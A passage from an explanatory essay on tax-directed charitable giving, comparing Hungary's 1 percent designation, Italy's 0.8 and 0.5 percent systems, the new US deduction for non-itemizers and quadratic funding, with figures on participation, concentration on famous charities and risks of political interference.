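Since 1997 Hungarians have been able to assign 1 percent of their income tax to a civil organization and a second 1 percent to a church or a purpose the government names. If taxpayers name nobody, the state keeps the money. In most years fewer than half of eligible taxpayers have named a civil organization. Well over 20,000 organizations have received money in a typical year, many of them small foundations attached to a local school, kindergarten or hospital. Animal shelters and charities for sick children are among the top recipients year after year.

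Hungarian taxpayers don't have an equal say, because 1 percent of a large tax bill is worth more than 1 percent of a small one. People who owe no income tax have no say. Since 2022, Hungary has exempted most earnings of workers under 25 from income tax, which saves them money but greatly reduces the amount they can direct.

Under the older of Italy's two systems for letting taxpayers direct public money, which began in 1990, the state sets aside 0.8 percent of income tax revenue for the Catholic Church, other religious bodies and the state's own social projects. Taxpayers can tick a box to choose a recipient, and the choices of those who do so determine how the whole sum is divided, including the part that comes from people who left the form blank. Around four in ten make a choice. If 30 out of every 100 taxpayers pick the Catholic Church and 10 pick something else, the Church receives 75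 percent of the money with the support of 30 percent of taxpayers. That is close to the real pattern, and the Church gets about €1 billion a year. Italy's Court of Auditors has repeatedly criticized this way of dividing the money.

Under the newer system, which dates from 2006, taxpayers can assign another 0.5 percent to a particular charity, university, research institute or amateur sports club, or to their own municipality, and the state keeps what nobody assigns. About 17 million people, roughly 40 percent of taxpayers, have done so in recent years, directing about €520 million a year to tens of thousands of organizations.

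Even so, AIRC, a famous charity that funds cancer research, gets far more than any other, around €70 million a year or more than 13 percent of the total. If the effective-number formula is applied to recipients instead of donors, that share alone keeps the effective number below about 55, however many small groups are on the list. Emergency, which runs hospitals in war zones, and Doctors Without Borders also do well every year. Unlike a village sports club, charities with large advertising budgets can remind millions of people of their name just before tax season.

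Still, 17 million people freely chose those names, and cancer research is a public good. The laws do less for causes that most people have never heard of. People filling in a tax form have a minute to decide and no reason to spend longer, since the donation costs them nothing.

False identities are a minor problem because the tax office already knows who everyone is, but the government's control over eligibility is a bigger one. In 2025 Hungary's governing party introduced a bill that would have let the government list foreign-funded organizations and bar them from receiving the 1 percent tax designations. Parliament postponed the vote after protests, but the proposal showed how easily a government could exclude its critics.

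### The American deduction for small gifts

The United States has chosen a weaker incentive, a new deduction for people who don't itemize. Individuals can deduct up to $1,000 and married couples up to $2,000. Only cash gifts to working charities qualify, so money put into a donor-advised fund (DAF) or most private foundations doesn't count.

Nobody has data yet on the use of the charitable deduction, because the first tax returns that include it are due in 2027. Early figures show no surge in giving, and the number of donors giving under $100 was still falling in the first quarter of 2026, though few people think about deductions that early in the year.

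Congress tried a temporary version for 2020, letting people who didn't itemize deduct up to $300 in donations. About 42 million tax returns claimed roughly $11 billion, an average of about $260, so many people must have claimed the maximum. On December 31 of that year, there were 28 percent more gifts of exactly $300 than a year earlier, according to the Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which collects charities' donation records. At least some donors knew about the rule and acted on it. The claims don't show how much of the $11 billion people would have given anyway.

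Experimental evidence suggests the deduction has a small effect. For someone in the 12 percent bracket who gives $500, it works like a 12 percent refund. Based on Clochard and colleagues' average for refunds, she would give about $44 more, and the Treasury would lose about $65. Someone who already gives $1,500 gets $120 back but has no new reason to give more, because she is past the cap. The deduction treats small donors more fairly than before, but it probably won't bring back many of the households that have stopped giving.

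### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who decides, and with what weight | Spread of causes | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match | Everyone who gives, by size of gift | Whatever the sponsor agrees to match | Low |
| Quadratic funding | Everyone who gives, with many small gifts counting most | Approved projects, so far mostly in one field | High without strong identity checks |
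| Hungary's 1 percent and Italy's 0.5 percent | Millions of taxpayers, by tax paid | Tens of thousands of groups, with a few famous names far ahead | Low for fraud, higher for political interference |
| Italy's 0.8 percent | Taxpayers who tick a box, one vote each | Religious bodies and the state | Low for fraud, but blank forms favor the leader |
| US deduction | Anyone who gives and doesn't itemize, by size of gift | Almost any charity | Some false claims, each worth little |

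The percentage laws let far more people decide where money goes than quadratic funding does. Gitcoin's largest rounds drew tens of thousands of people, while Italy's newer system draws about 17 million. But Italians' choices are concentrated on a few well-known causes. Quadratic funding could spread money more widely if a sponsor divided the pool among several fields and invited people from outside its own circle, which Gitcoin's sponsors have only partly done.

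A tax office could run a quadratic round with exactly one verified account per taxpayer, which would remove most of the false names. But a football club could still ask all its fans to tick the same box, and the government would still decide who could appear on the list. A private sponsor can run a round without government control of the list, but it has to verify its donors' identities, and careful checks put off some of the people with the least time and the fewest documents.

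None of these methods gives people much reason to learn about a cause they don't already know. Engelhorn's council gave people that reason, but it had only 50 members.
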